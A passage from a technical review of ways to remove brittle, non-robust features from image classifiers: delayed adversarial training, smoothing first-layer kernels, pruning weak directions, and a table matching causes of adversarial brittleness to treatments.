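If ordinary training already finds most of each robust feature, a developer could postpone the compute-intensive attacks. In *Ignition Phase*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained networks without attacks for 20 epochs and then adversarially for 80, and compared them with networks trained adversarially for all 100. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose from 70.16% to 72.97%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack hardly changed, at 36.23% and 36.21%. Training time fell by about 17%, close to the 18% reduction in computation expected from skipping ten-step PGD attacks in a fifth of the epochs.

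Robustness rose sharply within about five epochs of the switch to adversarial training. This speed fits feature purification, since removing a small part of each feature should take less time than learning new features. Wang and colleagues offer a similar but less specific explanation, that ordinary training gives the classes a structure that adversarial training can refine.

The ordinary phase has to be short. In a separate test, standard accuracy was 67.5% and robust accuracy was 40.13% without this phase. Both were at least as high when the phase took up 10% to 30% of the epochs, but they fell to 62.1% and 35.06% when it took up 60%. Because the total number of epochs was fixed, a longer ordinary phase also left less time for adversarial training.

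The method did not improve robustness on every dataset. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy fell slightly on CIFAR-100, from 16.63% to 16.23%, and on MNIST from 48.74% to 46.49%. The baselines also seem weak compared with the 54.37% that a WideResNet-28-10 had reached on CIFAR-10 without generated images, although the networks and training settings differed. The results support using the method to save computation, but give little reason to expect that it removes more brittle patterns than adversarial training alone.

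### Smoothing the first layer

Editing a finished network would take much less computation than retraining it. One idea is to suppress high-frequency patterns, meaning fine detail in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) reports that ordinary networks rely more on such detail, while robust networks depend strongly on coarse, low-frequency patterns.

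*High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) turns this into an edit. The first layer of an image network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, over the picture. If neighbouring weights in a kernel are similar, the kernel responds little to fine detail. Adversarially trained networks turned out to have smoother first-layer kernels than ordinary ones, so the researchers smoothed the kernels of finished networks by adding to each weight a multiple ρ of its eight neighbours:

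$$w_{i,j}\;\leftarrow\; w_{i,j}+\rho\sum_{(h,k)\in\mathcal{N}(i,j)} w_{h,k}$$

They repeated the border values to supply the missing neighbours at the kernel's edge. A 3 × 3 kernel that alternates between +1 and −1 like a chessboard responds to the finest possible detail. With ρ = 1, the formula turns all its weights into +1, so the kernel measures average brightness instead. A kernel of all +1s keeps its shape, but its weights become nine times larger.

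The researchers tested ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three L∞ budgets. They also used the smallest budget, 0.03 (about 8/255), for adversarial training.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.03 | Robust, ε = 0.06 | Robust, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, ρ = 0.25 | 74.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary, ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
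| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 40.3% | 13.8% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, ρ = 1 | 63.8% | 33.7% | 17.5% | 13.1% |

Smoothing the ordinary network lowered standard accuracy by 22.5 points and raised robust accuracy by 8.3 points at the smallest budget. The paper emphasises that the smoothed ordinary network beat the adversarially trained one at a budget of 0.09. It did so under PGD, with 7.8% accuracy against 3.8%, but both figures are below the 10% that always giving the same answer would achieve. Under a one-step attack, the adversarially trained network was still slightly ahead.

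The smoothed network's accuracy also barely changes between perturbation budgets of 0.03 and 0.09. PGD may have failed to find perturbations that exist, or the network may give many attacked images the same label regardless of their content. Neither would mean that smoothing the network had removed its brittle patterns. Part of the lost standard accuracy may come from the change of scale, since nobody retrained the later layers for the stronger signals from the first layer.

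Smoothing the adversarially trained network's kernels helped only against perturbations larger than the limit used in training. The paper concludes that robust networks tend to have smooth kernels, but that smooth kernels do not always make a network robust. This is partly because the attacker can still use coarse patterns, and partly because the link between a kernel's smoothness and image frequency holds clearly only in the first layer, since later layers do not receive the pixels directly.

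### Pruning and removing weak directions

Pruning deletes weights or units that seem unimportant. In *Reducing Exploitation of Data Idiosyncrasy Helps Robustify Trained Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried a version of pruning on fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. They divide an image into content that people perceive, predictive information that people don't perceive, and noise. Under their assumptions, a network that used only the perceptible content would have smaller weights than one that also used the rest, so they looked for simple ways to shrink a trained network's weights.

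One edit removes columns of the weight matrix that are active on less than p% of the training images. The other breaks the matrix down into independent directions and deletes those with the smallest singular values, which are the factors by which the layer stretches its input along each direction. Wu and colleagues also combined the two edits and tried values of p from 0 to 99 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

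They report that a slight loss of standard accuracy sometimes brought a large gain in robustness. But in their first experiment, they computed the perturbations on the original network and tested them on the edited ones. Such perturbations can fail on a network that is just as easy to attack directly. Random flips and crops undid most of the ensemble attack's perturbations, so an edit that slightly moves the decision boundary could plausibly do the same. The gains in this experiment are therefore not evidence of cleansing.

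Deleting the smallest singular values also has a theoretical problem. It leaves the largest singular value unchanged, and that value is the most the layer can amplify a perturbation. In the example with a million patterns, all the hidden units share the same mixture, so the layer stretches its input by a factor of 401 along the mixture direction and by a factor of 1 along every other. Deleting the smallest values would remove the pure patterns and keep the mixture, which is the opposite of what a developer wants. Pruning rarely active units would be no better, because each pattern is present in only 0.04% of inputs and every unit would look unimportant.

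Deleting the direction with the largest singular value would cleanse that example almost perfectly. The dense perturbation would no longer have any effect, and the answers on ordinary inputs would stay the same. This works because all units in the example share a single mixture that contributes nothing useful. But in a photograph classifier, the directions that a layer amplifies most may also carry predictive patterns, and a developer doesn't know which ones are contaminated.

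The law of robustness is another reason to prune cautiously, because pruning is safe only if the network has spare parameters or no longer fits noisy labels.

Attempts to reduce superposition have not produced a working way to edit brittle patterns out of a trained model either. Widening a narrow layer barely improved robustness in the transformers that Stevinson and colleagues studied. Counting a model's features does not show whether brittle patterns have been removed, because adversarial training, which makes models more robust, sometimes increases the number of features.

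### Matching the treatment to the cause

| Cause of brittleness | Treatment | Best evidence that it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Correct them, or stop training before the network memorises them | The squares network was robust after one epoch and brittle after twenty | Leaves useful non-robust features |
| Too few examples | Adversarial training with unlabelled or generated images | Robust accuracy rose from 54.37% to 64.53% in a WideResNet-28-10 | The gain levels off |
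| Useful non-robust features | Adversarial training, or ordinary training on a robustified set | At an L2 budget of 0.5, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 70.90% and 21.85% respectively | Lowers standard accuracy |
| Dense mixtures | Adversarial training, which can start from an ordinary network | Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 46.0% in a ResNet-34 | Proved only for two-layer networks |
| Too few parameters | A larger network with adversarial training | Small MNIST networks failed to train against PGD, while larger ones succeeded | Size alone does little under ordinary training |
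| Overlapping features | A wider layer, or training that makes features overlap less | Toy networks with a dimension for every class resisted attack | No proven edit for image networks |

Adversarial training appears in most rows because it penalises whatever the attack can exploit, regardless of the cause. It is therefore useful for removing brittle patterns, but its success doesn't show what caused them. The ResNet-34 result, for example, would look much the same if the network had lost useful non-robust features and never contained dense mixtures.

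Early stopping is more informative because it can show whether a network turns brittle only after it has become accurate. If so, correcting the labels is worth trying, even alongside adversarial training.

### Why removal is rarely surgical

A developer could delete brittle patterns one at a time only if each had its own unit or direction. In feature purification, every unit is partly contaminated, so deleting all contaminated units would delete the whole network. The developer instead has to adjust the weights of nearly every unit slightly. Goh's mixed features present the same difficulty, because removing one would also remove the robust part that makes it useful.

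If brittle patterns are fragments of robust ones, as Springer and colleagues suggest, deleting every fragile texture of a dog also deletes the robust patterns that identify it. A robust network has to combine the fragments so that no small change to the input can reverse many of them at once. Filtering or pruning cannot change how the network uses its features in this way.

Removing brittle patterns from some layers does not necessarily keep them out of the others. When Allen-Zhu and Li froze the adversarially trained lower layers and trained the upper ones normally, robust accuracy returned to 0%. A developer who fine-tunes a robust network on ordinary images for a new task should therefore test its robustness again.

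Even perfect removal can lower accuracy, because a useful non-robust feature is by definition informative about ordinary inputs. *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports such a drop in object detection. Removing high frequencies, which carry fine detail, from the COCO validation images of everyday scenes lowered a detector's mean average precision, a standard score for finding and naming objects, from 35.6% to 27.5%. With only the high frequencies, the detector scored 10.7%. Detecting small objects may depend especially on fine detail. Yet in 1,684 of the 5,000 images, the detector recognised some objects better without it. The researchers did not retrain the detector on filtered images, so the test probably overstates the permanent loss of accuracy from removing fine detail, but retraining could not recover information that only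 the fine detail contained.
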